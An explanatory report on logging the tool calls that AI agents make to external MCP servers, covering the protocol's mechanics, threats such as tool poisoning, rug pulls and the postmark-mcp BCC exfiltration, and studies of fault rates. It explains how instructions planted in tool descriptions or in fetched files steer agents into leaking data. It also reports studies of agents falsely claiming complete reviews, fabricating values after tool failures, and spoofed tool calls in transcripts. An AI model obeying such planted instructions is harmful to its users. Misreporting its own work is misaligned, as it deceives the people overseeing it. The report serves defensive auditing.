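# Logging the tool calls that AI agents make to external servers

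## What happens when an agent calls a tool on an external server?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model only produces text, and the software turns some of that text into actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending an email. Developers call each available action a tool. A few tools are usually built into the application, but many more are in separate programs written by other companies or volunteers. Applications usually reach those programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

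The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for the messages between an AI application and a program that provides tools. Without a shared standard, every application needs its own connecting code for every tool. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers designed the protocol at Anthropic, which published it in November 2024. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted it since December 2025.

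Use of the protocol has grown very fast. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written by two of its lead maintainers, reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software development kits (SDKs, the libraries programmers use to build MCP software) in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, compared with a little over 90 million for November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly, but tool calls have also risen sharply. By August 2026, tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level, according to *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), which gives no absolute number. On the supply side, the Official MCP Registry, a public catalogue, held 49,562 records on October 24, 2026. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*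 (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that 31,326 of these listed a usable web address.

### Host, client and tool server

The *host* is the AI application, such as a coding assistant or a chat program. It runs the model and manages the connections. For each server it connects to, the host creates a *client*, a component that communicates only with that server, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The *tool server* is the program that offers the tools. MCP's *Architecture overview* gives Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, as an example of a host. VS Code creates one client when a user connects it to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and another if the user then adds a server that reads local files.

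A tool server is third-party if the agent's operator did not write it, regardless of where it runs. This includes a program that a developer downloads and runs on a laptop, as well as a service in another company's data centre.

Servers can also offer stored data and ready-made prompts, but tools matter most here because the model decides when to use them. In an ordinary program, a library function runs where a programmer wrote a call to it. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* that in an MCP host, by default, the programmer only connects the server, and the model chooses which tools to call and when.

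### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to find articles about otters, and the host has a connection to a server with a search tool. Before the model can use the tool it has to know that the tool exists, so the client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with its tool definitions. Each one, as Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays down, has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments that the tool accepts. For the search tool it might look like this (an invented example):

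```json
{
  "name": "search",
  "description": "Search the article archive by keyword.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "q": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["q"]
  }
}
```

The host gathers the tool definitions from all its connected servers and adds them to the model's context, the text from which it works, next to the user's question. Whoever wrote a server therefore wrote some of the text that guides the model. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers on the internet, notes that the model takes tool descriptions as trusted context before it composes any arguments. A server may add, remove or reword tools while the agent is at work, and a client can keep using an old copy of the tool list for as long as the server's reply permits.

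The model now picks `search` and writes the arguments. The host intercepts this output and passes it to the right client. MCP's maintainers recommend that a person always be able to refuse a call at this point, but the specification does not require it. Majeed and colleagues studied 1,723 open-source hosts on GitHub, using a language model to classify most of the code, and found that only 37.2% wait for approval before running a tool. This figure counts large and small projects equally, so it does not measure the share of calls that run without approval.

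The client then sends a `tools/call` request. The example below is adapted from the July 2026 release post of the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. It adds two fields that every request must carry but the post leaves out, the protocol version and the client's capabilities. It also changes the order of the fields, which makes no difference in JSON.

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "tools/call",
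  "id": 1,
  "params": {
    "arguments": { "q": "otters" },
    "name": "search",
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "version": "1.0", "name": "my-app" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outer layer is JSON-RPC, a simple, general format for requesting that another program run a named procedure. The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. The `name` identifies the tool, `arguments` holds its inputs, and `_meta` holds details about the sender. The request has no field for the user's question or the model's reasons for choosing the tool, so the server receives only whatever information about the conversation the model puts in the arguments.

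Next the server acts. It might look in a local index, query a database or call some other company's service, and MCP does not govern any of this. The protocol covers the messages that go in and come out. When the work is finished the server sends back a tool result, for instance this invented one:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
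      { "type": "text", "text": "2 articles: River otters return; How sea otters use stones" }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

Results can hold images, audio, links and structured data as well as text. If the request is faulty, for example because it names a tool that does not exist, the server returns a JSON-RPC error instead of a result. If the tool fails while running, the server returns a result with `isError` set to true and an explanation, which the client should show to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. A server may also reply that it needs more input from the user, such as a confirmation. The client then collects the answer and sends the whole call again under a new `id`, so what the user sees as one action can involve two requests.

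Finally, the host adds the result to the conversation and the model reads it. Text from the server has now entered the context twice, first as a tool description and then as a result. The model may then answer the user or, as often happens, call another tool. In the Agentic AI Foundation's example, helping someone prepare for a meeting can take separate calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive.

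### Two transports

The messages look the same wherever the server runs, but they travel in one of two ways.

Model Context Protocol's *stdio* defines the stdio transport, in which the client starts the server as a child process on the same machine. Stdio is short for standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. The client writes each message as one line to the server's standard input and reads the replies, also one per line, from its standard output. The server may also write free-form text to a separate error channel, which the client may ignore.

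A child process ordinarily runs with the permissions of the user who started its parent. A stdio server can therefore open any file and make any network connection that the user can, even if its tools don't need to. Calling such a server "local" describes only how the client communicates with it. It doesn't limit what the server does, and many stdio servers exist to call a service on the internet.

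Some hosts can narrow these permissions. VS Code can confine a stdio server to chosen files and network domains, but only on macOS and Linux and only if the user turns the restriction on. The tradeoff is that VS Code automatically approves tool calls to a confined server.

The alternative is the Model Context Protocol's Streamable HTTP, in which the tool server is a web service. It runs as an independent process, usually on somebody else's computers, and serves many clients at one web address. The client sends every message as a separate HTTP POST, the kind of request a browser uses to submit a form. It also copies the method and the tool name into the request's headers, where network equipment can read them without parsing the body. The server replies with a single message or with a short stream that ends in the result. A remote server receives only what the client sends, so it has no automatic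 access to the user's files, but the user's machine has no record of what the server did with the data it received.

### What a configuration file holds

A host has to know which servers to start or contact. Most hosts keep this list in a file: 85.2% of those that Majeed and colleagues studied do so. The entries differ with the transport, as in this example adapted from VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*:

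```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "playwright": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@playwright/mcp@latest"]
    },
    "remote-docs": {
      "type": "http",
      "url": "(web address of the service)"
    }
  }
}
```

The `playwright` entry is for a stdio server that controls a web browser. It holds a launch command and its arguments, as a user would type them in a terminal. The command, `npx`, fetches a package from a public repository and runs it. Because the arguments specify the latest version, the same entry can start different code next month even if no one has edited the file. A stdio entry can also set environment variables, which many servers use to receive passwords or API keys.

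The entry for a Streamable HTTP server gives a web address instead of a launch command. If the service needs them, the entry also includes headers with an access token or settings for signing in.

MCP does not standardise the file in which a host lists its servers. The widely used hosts Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf each keep this file in a different place, and Majeed and colleagues found no common file name across their sample. The format also varies. VS Code's own files list servers under `servers`, while the portable files it also supports use `mcpServers`. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, treats an entry without a `type` as a stdio server, so it skips an entry that has a web address but no `type`. A program that reads or edits these files must therefore account for each host's file location, name and format.

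### The July 2026 revision

MCP identifies its versions by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. It changed how a client and a server begin.

Under the earlier versions, a client opened every connection with a handshake. It sent an `initialize` request with its name, its capabilities and the protocol version it wanted, then waited for the server to reply with its own details before doing anything else. Over HTTP, the server could then issue a session identifier, which the client repeated in each later request. This was awkward for large services, because a company that ran its server on many machines had to either route each client back to the machine that held its session or share the sessions among all the machines.

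The new version drops both the handshake and the session. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in `_meta`, as in the otter example, so any machine can handle it. Clients should also include their name there. A client can send an optional `server/discover` request to find out a server's abilities in advance. If a server needs to keep track of something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it returns an identifier in a tool result, and the model passes this back as an ordinary argument in the next call.

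A single captured request now normally shows which application sent it, although the application supplies that name itself and its user can configure it not to. But the protocol no longer provides a session identifier that groups the calls from one connection, so anyone recording the calls has to group them another way, for example by using the trace identifiers whose names the revision standardizes.

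The older versions are still in use. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 remote servers at random from the registry and sent each one new-style and one old-style opening request, in October 2026 and again in November. Many demanded a login or did not respond. Among those that revealed a version, 79.7% answered only the old handshake in October and 72.9% in November. Part of that drop came from old servers going offline. Among the 540 servers that revealed a version both times, the share fell from 78.1% to 73.1%, and more than half of the servers that added the new version were under a single domain. The sample counts busy and abandoned servers equally, so it does not measure traffic. The old handshake is also the client's default in the official TypeScript SDK, according to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, part of the SDK's documentation. For now, any program that records MCP messages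 needs to handle both forms.

### Where a record could be made

The otter search can be logged at several points. The host has the user's question, the tool definitions, the model's choice and the result. Between the client and the server, the messages can be logged in full, but without the surrounding conversation. They travel over a pair of channels on the user's machine for a stdio server, and over a network connection for a Streamable HTTP server. The server can log both the request and what it did to fulfil it. For a local server, the operating system is another possible logging point, because it handles every file the server opens and every connection it makes, whatever the messages contain. When the server is remote, the agent's operator can reach only the host and the near end of the connection.

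## How can a third-party tool server do harm, and how common are the faults?

A tool server is malicious if someone wrote or altered it to do harm, and vulnerable if its author accidentally left a flaw that others can exploit. Nearly all published measurements of MCP security concern vulnerable servers, but the best-known incident, the postmark-mcp package of 2025, involved a malicious one. Harm can also come through a server that is neither, for example when it fetches a web page in which a stranger has planted instructions for the model.

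### What a malicious server can reach

A malicious stdio server runs with the user's permissions, so it can copy the user's files elsewhere as soon as the host starts it, without having to trick the model. As *Exposed by Design* notes, it also inherits the environment of the process that started it, which may include passwords and API keys for other services. None of this requires a tool call, and the server can still offer a tool that works perfectly while the MCP messages look normal.

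A remote server has only what the client sends it, including any access token the user has granted. It can keep the data, misuse the token or return false results, but it can't open files on the user's machine unless something on that machine is faulty.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, cites a flaw in mcp-remote, a client package for connecting to remote servers. During sign-in, a server tells the client which web address to use for authorization. The package handled that address unsafely, so a malicious server could run commands on the user's computer before the client had requested any tools.

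### Tool poisoning

A malicious server can also do harm by manipulating the model. In tool poisoning, a form of prompt injection, the server's author writes malicious instructions in the description field of a tool definition. The model reads the definitions from every connected server before it chooses a tool, so it may obey these instructions without ever calling the poisoned tool.

One server's definition can therefore change how the model uses another server's tools. A poisoned description might contain an instruction to add an extra recipient to every message the model sends through the user's email tool. A log of tool calls would show a strange request to an uncompromised email server, but no call to the server that supplied the description. To find the cause, an investigator would also need the tool definitions.

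The instruction can be in several places. Shen and colleagues point out that an input schema can include a description of each argument, and that the model reads these descriptions too. The protocol does not check any of this text.

How often a model obeys planted instructions depends on the model, the task and the wording. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) tested four models in 2,579 runs of scenarios involving email, documents and cryptocurrency. An attack counted as successful only if the recorded messages connected the planted material to an actual violation, such as confidential text going to the attacker's address. Tool poisoning succeeded in 22.6% of its runs. Attacks in which a malicious server returned hostile content or steered the agent towards another tool succeeded in 34.5%. The hostile server was already connected in these laboratory tests, so the rates can't be used to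 estimate how many hostile servers exist.

### Changes after approval

A user's review of a server covers only the version they reviewed. The server's author may later reword the tool definitions, or change only the code behind them. The operator of a remote server can do either without changing anything on the user's machine. Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a server turns harmful after gaining its users' trust.

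Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often servers change. The study took a complete copy of the official MCP registry in August 2026, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, and compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, their packages or their web addresses. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, which the study defines as the identifiers staying the same while the text or destination behind them changed. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days.

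Much of this must be ordinary upkeep. Any rewording of a server's registry description counts as a silent change, and 36.4% of the servers had a reworded description. More worrying, 370 servers (4.2%) kept the same registry name while their remote address changed to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations and does not claim that any was malicious. But a migration and a takeover look the same in the registry, and MCP has no message that warns existing users of either.

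The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the census could not detect changes to the text that models read. A client can detect these changes by pinning the definitions, which means keeping a copy of the approved text and comparing it with what the server sends later. But pinning doesn't detect new code behind an unchanged definition, which is how the postmark-mcp attack worked.

### The postmark-mcp package

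Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' applications, publishes an official MCP server on GitHub so that AI assistants can send messages through it. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that a developer had copied this code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, the main public repository for JavaScript packages.

The first fifteen or so versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to September 17, added one line of code that put the developer's address in the hidden-copy (BCC) field of every email the server sent. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, gives the same version and method. The entry appeared on September 26, nine days after the release.

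An agent using the package had no sign of this, because it requested an email and the server returned a confirmation that the email had been sent. The server added the extra recipient after the request arrived, so a log of MCP messages would not have contained the attacker's address. Koi told users to search their email logs for it instead. The MCP log would still have helped afterwards, by showing which emails passed through the server and therefore which passwords and documents the developer might now have.

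The scale of the damage is uncertain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that the package affected about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The company calls this guesswork, and it sells a product that blocks such packages. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts downloads at a little over 1,643 before the package was removed from npm. The real number of victims may well be lower than 300, because one organisation can account for many downloads and some users may never have moved to version 1.0.16.

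The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this didn't remove the copies people had already installed. Automatic updating made matters worse, because a configuration entry that specifies the latest version, like the browser example in the previous section, would have fetched version 1.0.16 without the user doing anything.

The attacker in this case impersonated a genuine product. In older package repositories, attackers have also taken over honest maintainers' accounts and published harmful releases from them. Attackers can also reach a server through the libraries it depends on, particularly if the server accepts any future version of them. Kraishan scanned the code of a set of servers and found loose or unverified dependencies of this kind in 3.0% of them.

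### Hostile text from an honest server

Much of what a tool server returns was written by strangers. A search tool returns web pages, an email tool returns messages from anyone who knows the address, and a code-hosting tool returns files and comments from the public. Any of this text can contain instructions, and a model cannot reliably distinguish these from the commands it should follow.

Shen and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which an assistant connected to GitHub read a file in a public repository. The file contained instructions to use a second tool to send out data from the user's private repositories. The tools worked as designed. The user had allowed the assistant to read both public and private files, but had not considered what might happen if it read both in one session.

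Attackers can also plant instructions in images, such as screenshots or scanned documents. Hao and Tan found that this type of attack succeeded 38.7% of the time, the highest rate of the three types they tested. They warn that developers often clean and log only the text that reaches a model, which leaves images unexamined.

### Ordinary software flaws

Most faults that researchers find in MCP servers are familiar from other software. Command injection is a typical one. For example, a tool might look up a domain name by pasting its argument into a command line. If the code doesn't check the argument, someone can supply one that the operating system runs as an additional command.

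Programmers have known about this mistake for decades. But with MCP, the model writes the arguments, and it may have just read an email or web page from the attacker. An attacker can therefore reach a vulnerable server on a private laptop without connecting to it.

Tools can also be unsafe in combination, even when each has its own safeguards. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool for running commands and another for writing files. The command tool refuses anything on a list of dangerous commands, but it checks only the command line, not the contents of a script that the file tool has just written. In another case, a browser server's tools for opening a page, clicking on it and uploading a file could together send a private file to a hostile website. The server's maker first told the researchers that the problem was out of scope, then changed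 how the server handles uploads about two weeks later. Each of these calls could look normal in a log. To spot the problem, a reader would have to see them together and in order, which is harder now that the protocol no longer groups calls by session.

Some tool servers give access to unauthorized users. Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents and workflows, can act as a tool server by offering those workflows as tools over MCP. IBM handles reports of Langflow's security flaws, and its *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* describes two faults that an attacker could combine on a default installation. Langflow gave an administrator's access token to anyone on the network who asked for one. A feature meant only to check Python code also ran parts of it, so anyone with the token could run code on the server.

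Another bulletin, IBM's *Unauthenticated Cross-User MCP Resource Access and Tool Execution*, describes a flaw in the web address at which Langflow accepts MCP requests. An attacker without an account could list other users' private tools, read their files and run tools with an administrator's privileges. The attack worked even on projects protected with OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account. Langflow can also connect to other MCP servers as a client, and IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* lists weaknesses in how it manages those connections. Some of these weaknesses could let an attacker run commands.

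In October 2026 IBM announced two more critical flaws in Langflow, which affected every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. One let an attacker bypass the login, and the other let an attacker without an account run code on the server. IBM connected the code-execution flaw to the listing of tools over MCP, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). IBM attributed one of the flaws in the same bulletin to an incomplete fix of the automatic login. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains how an attacker could combine the two critical flaws. The login flaw gives the attacker an administrator's session, which is enough to create a workflow containing the attacker's own code. Version 1.13.0, released on October 22, fixes both flaws and turns automatic login off by default.

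It is unclear whether anyone has used this pair of flaws in an attack. On October 30 neither was in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, though The Hacker News counted six other Langflow flaws there. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported on September 1 that attackers were using an earlier Langflow flaw that also let outsiders run code without an account. In attacks like these the intruder connects directly to the server, so a log kept by the host of an honest user's agent would not record them.

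### Measuring the faults

Published fault rates for open-source MCP servers vary widely. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, ran code-analysis programs on 222 Python repositories and found at least one weakness in 86.0% of them. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found at least one weakness in 15.2%. The table also includes the two other large studies from 2026.

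| Study | What it examined | Main result | Check on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 live servers on the internet, July 2026 | 68 vulnerabilities | The author verified all 68 by hand |
| Zha and colleagues | Code of 10,121 servers, collected April to July 2025 | 27,123 reported findings | Analysts reproduced 124 of a sample of 150 |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 servers in the official registry, August 2026 | 15.2% of servers with at least one finding | One person judged 165 of 294 sampled findings correct |
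| Kumar and colleagues | Code of 222 Python repositories on GitHub | 86.0% with at least one weakness | A language model assisted with checking |

#### Live servers

Of these studies, only *Exposed by Design* tested servers in live use. Its author, an independent researcher, gathered possible addresses from eleven sources, including package registries and search engines for internet-connected machines. In four rounds during July 2026, a program sent each address an MCP greeting, and 640 different servers gave a valid reply. A second program then tested 414 of them for known types of fault. After checking the strongest findings by hand, the author had 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. By the time of the paper, 19 were public and the other 49 were still under embargo to give the maintainers time to fix them.

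In one published case, a document-search tool passed the user's query unchecked into a database command. In another, a tool for fetching web pages would apparently also fetch from an internal address where cloud providers keep a machine's credentials. The evidence for this was indirect. The request took 11.9 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for a comparison request, and the author did not retrieve any credentials. The count of 68 is of vulnerabilities, not servers, so dividing it by 414 doesn't give the share of servers that were vulnerable.

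In the study, 91.8% of the tested servers (380 of 414) lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token, so the paper can mislead when it sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, although some of the tokens in this study were empty or easy to guess. A more direct measure comes from the July 21 round, in which 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without a credential. This isn't always a fault, since a server that searches public documentation may have no reason to require a login.

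How the study chose its servers also raises the 91.8%. It excluded servers that returned an authentication error to the greeting, which would include many of those with proper access control. The figure therefore covers only servers that accepted a greeting from an unauthenticated client.

Across the 640 servers, the study also counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands without authentication. This is potentially the most dangerous fault, because a stranger could use such a tool to take control of the machine it runs on. However, the author identified the tools mainly from their names and descriptions, and sent them no commands other than harmless tests. One server can have several such tools, so the number of servers involved is smaller.

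Of the 464 servers that replied on July 21, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. The study could not reach stdio servers, which the author thinks may be the majority. No one else has repeated the manual checks.

#### Source code

Zha and colleagues worked from source code, which let them include servers that run only on users' own machines. They collected projects from GitHub and four online marketplaces, then discarded duplicates and anything without tools, which left 10,121 servers offering 90,200 tools. They assumed that the server is honest and the attacker is an outsider who can trigger calls to its tools, so they didn't look for malicious servers.

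The program SCAN-MCP first finds the code behind each tool. A language model then looks for paths by which untrusted input could reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or reading a file. It does this for single tools and for sequences of up to four. Simple fixed rules discard suggestions that don't fit together. The program counts a remaining suggestion as a reported finding only after the model has written a sketch of an attack and stated what visible effect it should have. The program reported 27,123 findings, 31% of which involved a sequence of tools.

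SCAN-MCP's findings are predictions by a language model, so the researchers tested its reports on 100 servers, drawn at random in proportion to the marketplaces and programming languages in the collection. SCAN-MCP had produced 150 reports on these servers. Analysts set up each server in an isolated virtual machine, ran the reported attack and counted the report as confirmed only if the stated effect occurred. They confirmed 124 reports (82.7%, 95% confidence interval 76.7% to 88.7%). Some of the other 26 may also be real, because the analysts counted a report as unconfirmed if they lacked the login or storage service needed to test it.

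Of the 20 reports about sequences of tools, 19 were confirmed, all on nine of the 100 servers. When the researchers ran the last tool of each confirmed sequence alone, the harmful effect never appeared. This is good evidence that the danger came from the combination of tools.

The sample doesn't support an estimate of about 22,400 real vulnerabilities (82.7% of 27,123). Sampled servers averaged 1.5 reports each, compared with 2.7 in the full collection. Servers with 50 or more tools accounted for almost a third of all reports about sequences, but for none of the sequence reports that the analysts checked. Several reports can also describe the same underlying mistake.

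The program also misses faults. When the researchers switched off some of its filters and ran it on the same 100 servers, they confirmed 44 more findings but got many more false alarms. The code is from mid-2025, and some of it will have changed since.

#### The registry census

Kraishan's census used a simpler scanner, which searched up to 40 files from each repository for 31 text patterns associated with eight kinds of weakness. It flagged 9.6% of servers for listening on every network connection, switching authentication off or accepting requests from any website, which was by far the most common result.

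Text patterns produce many false findings. In this study, one person read 294 of the flagged findings and judged 56% of them correct. Accuracy was 93% for loose dependencies, where the fault is almost entirely visible in the matched text, but 17% for command injection, which depends on whether outside input reaches the command. A text search can't trace that input.

Kraishan then multiplied each rate by the scanner's accuracy for that type of weakness. The estimate for command injection fell from 1.06% of servers to 0.18%, and the estimate for open network access fell from 9.6% to 6.8%. The estimated share of servers with any high-severity weakness fell from 11.1% to roughly 7.6%. These estimates depend on one person's judgement, and they are low because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add faults that the scanner missed.

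Servers with silent changes between versions had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that careless development causes both, and the association does not show that the changes caused the faults. GitHub stars were a poor guide to safety, as they had almost no correlation with the number of findings and only a modest protective effect once the analysis allowed for the size and age of the code.

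### Why the rates differ

The choice of scanner can greatly change how many faults a study reports. Zha and colleagues ran five programs on the same 100 servers and checked all the reports in the same way. Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, produced 141 reports, of which they confirmed 27. A scanner from Tencent produced 191, of which they confirmed 70. One from Cisco produced two, both wrong. A language model working without SCAN-MCP's extra steps produced 126, and about half were real. Differences in raw scanner output may therefore reflect the choice of scanner more than the faults in MCP servers.

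The studies also count different things. Kumar and colleagues count a repository if it has any weakness on a standard list of programming errors. SCAN-MCP reports a fault only when it can propose an attack. *Exposed by Design* reports only what its author could confirm on a running server.

Studies also differ in whether they sample registry entries, source code or live servers. A registry entry may point to code that no longer exists. In Kraishan's census, 2,548 servers listed repositories that didn't resolve. Source code on GitHub includes abandoned experiments that nobody runs, and it doesn't show how an operator has configured a live copy. That configuration may make a fault harmless, if the server sits behind a company's login system, or make sound code dangerous, if authentication is switched off. Testing live servers reveals the actual configuration, but outsiders can test only the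 ones they can reach.

None of these studies weights servers by use. The median server in the scanned part of the registry had one star on GitHub, and a few popular servers may receive most of the traffic, so the share of tool calls that go to a faulty server could be much higher or lower than the share of servers with faults. I would put the most weight on the figures that a person has checked and treat the rest as leads for further inspection.

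### How many servers are malicious?

No study here gives a usable estimate. The closest is Kraishan's search for tool poisoning, which found no cases in 14,353 servers. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, but only for open poisoning of the kind used in published demonstrations, because the search patterns could have missed disguised instructions.

*Exposed by Design* lists 47 of its 414 servers under tool poisoning, which seems to contradict this, but it uses a wider category. The category includes servers whose definitions changed between two requests without notice, which can happen for innocent reasons. The 47 also come largely from automatic tests, so they are not all confirmed attacks, and the author advises readers to treat such counts as estimates.

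Both methods would probably have missed postmark-mcp, because its harmful line was in its code, not in its tool definitions. Koi noticed it because version 1.0.16 behaved differently from earlier versions.

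## Why are the agent's and the server's own records not enough?

After an incident, an investigator can usually find some account of what an agent did. The agent ends its work with a message to the user, the host may save a transcript, and the tool server and the service behind it may each keep a log. A separate record of tool calls is worth having only if these accounts leave important gaps.

### The agent's account of its work

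Many users read little more than the agent's final message. The model writes that message, and MCP has no step that checks it against the calls the host made.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how often such messages are misleading. They gave twelve models up to five review tasks, such as auditing the code of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model's context window could hold all the files. The eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line applications, and the four open-weight models in Claude Code. The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool result. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

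An agent that admits leaving work unfinished has not made a false report, so the researchers used a language model to compare each agent's final message and saved report with the list of files it had and had not opened. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose that its review was incomplete. The combined rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file.

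These rates come from demanding tasks. The researchers used large collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the figures to agents' work in general.

The rate in ordinary use seems to be lower, though still high. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. They checked each report's claims against the preceding conversation and tool records. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted those records or went beyond what they supported.

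Agents rarely invent tool calls when they make such claims. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected when users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, and only 3.8% misreported which actions the agent had taken. One agent reported "Done" after merging some changes, passing 225 tests and pushing the result, but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the user's pull request (a proposal to merge code) had not changed. A list of tool names would not expose an error like this, so the investigator also needs the arguments of each call.

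An agent's closing message also leaves out most of its work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 5,851 SWE-chat sessions with 355,942 tool calls and found that the closing messages mentioned about one action in eleven. These omissions aren't dishonest, since a summary should be shorter than the work. But the share of actions mentioned was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so a message that leaves out a lot doesn't indicate that the work needs correcting.

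The same study also tried to measure false claims, but abandoned the result because the language model judging them agreed with a human coder in only 55 of 99 cases. Smyth and colleagues used a model as judge too, but they asked it an easier question and gave it the list of unopened files.

#### When a tool fails

When a third-party server returns nothing useful, the model still has to respond to the user. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation by asking for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and making the tool always return something unusable. In the main results, which cover 688 questions put to gemini-2.5-flash, a 2025 model, 14.10% of responses presented a value that the tool's result could not support or gave a false reason for declining.

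Whether the model answered dishonestly depended almost entirely on how the tool labelled the failure. When the result had an error status, the model never gave a dishonest answer under the main prompt. When the status was "ok" but the tool had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of responses were dishonest. The experiment did not use MCP, but the protocol's `isError` field serves a similar purpose, so a server that fails without setting it probably creates the same risk. The user would see a confident answer, and only the stored result would show that the server had supplied no usable value.

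Better prompting can remove much of the problem. When the researchers required the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered, the dishonest share fell to 0.87%.

A model can also write out a tool call that never runs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports rates of fabricated tool use from 0.0% to 42.5% across 13 older models, among runs it classed as semantically wrong. The test software partly caused this. In 462 of 469 proprietary-model runs without a tool call, the model had written an action and a final answer together, and the software accepted the answer and stopped before carrying out the action. The model's text would appear to contain a call, but a log of messages to the tool would be empty.

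Most of the tool calls in these studies were to built-in or simulated tools, and none specifically measures false reports about third-party MCP servers. The studies are good evidence for keeping a record that the model does not write, but the host could keep that record.

### The host's transcript

A host's transcript is a saved copy of the conversation, usually with the tool calls and their results. The host's software records the calls as it makes them, so the transcript is much better evidence than the model's summary. Smyth and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both relied on transcripts to identify false reports.

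The transcript is not enough if nobody examines it carefully. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and transcripts and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.71% of them. When they gave it a procedure based on the kinds of error they had already catalogued, it caught 86.98% and raised fewer false alarms.

The contents of a transcript depend on the host. The US National Security Agency (NSA) guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) notes that the protocol's specification gives basic advice on logging but leaves audit requirements to whoever builds the software. One host may therefore keep full results for a long time while another keeps only part of them or deletes them sooner. Tool definitions are a particular concern because investigators need them to trace tool poisoning, but hosts don't have to save them.

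Smyth and colleagues ran into these differences with subagents, which the main agent starts to do part of a task. Each command-line application stored subagent activity in its own way. The researchers had to collect and merge the subagents' separate session records before they could tell which files an agent had covered. Someone who missed those records might conclude that no agent had opened a file that a subagent had read.

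Even a detailed transcript may not settle a dispute. Yang and colleagues collected 395 challenged claims and could not classify 56 of them (14%) because the records did not establish the state of the work at the relevant time. For example, a transcript can show that an agent sent a command without showing what the command changed on a remote machine.

Transcripts can also be open to tampering. If the host stores them as ordinary files on the user's machine, the agent or a stdio server running with the user's permissions may be able to alter them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, that found spoofed tool calls in some agents' transcripts. A second log in the same folder would be just as exposed, so a separate record improves on the host's only if neither the agent nor the servers can rewrite it.

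### The server's log

The server is the best place to record what a tool did after the request arrived, such as which query it sent to a database. An operator who controls the server's code can add that logging. With a third-party server, the log contains whatever the server's author or the company running it chose to record, and either of them may be under investigation.

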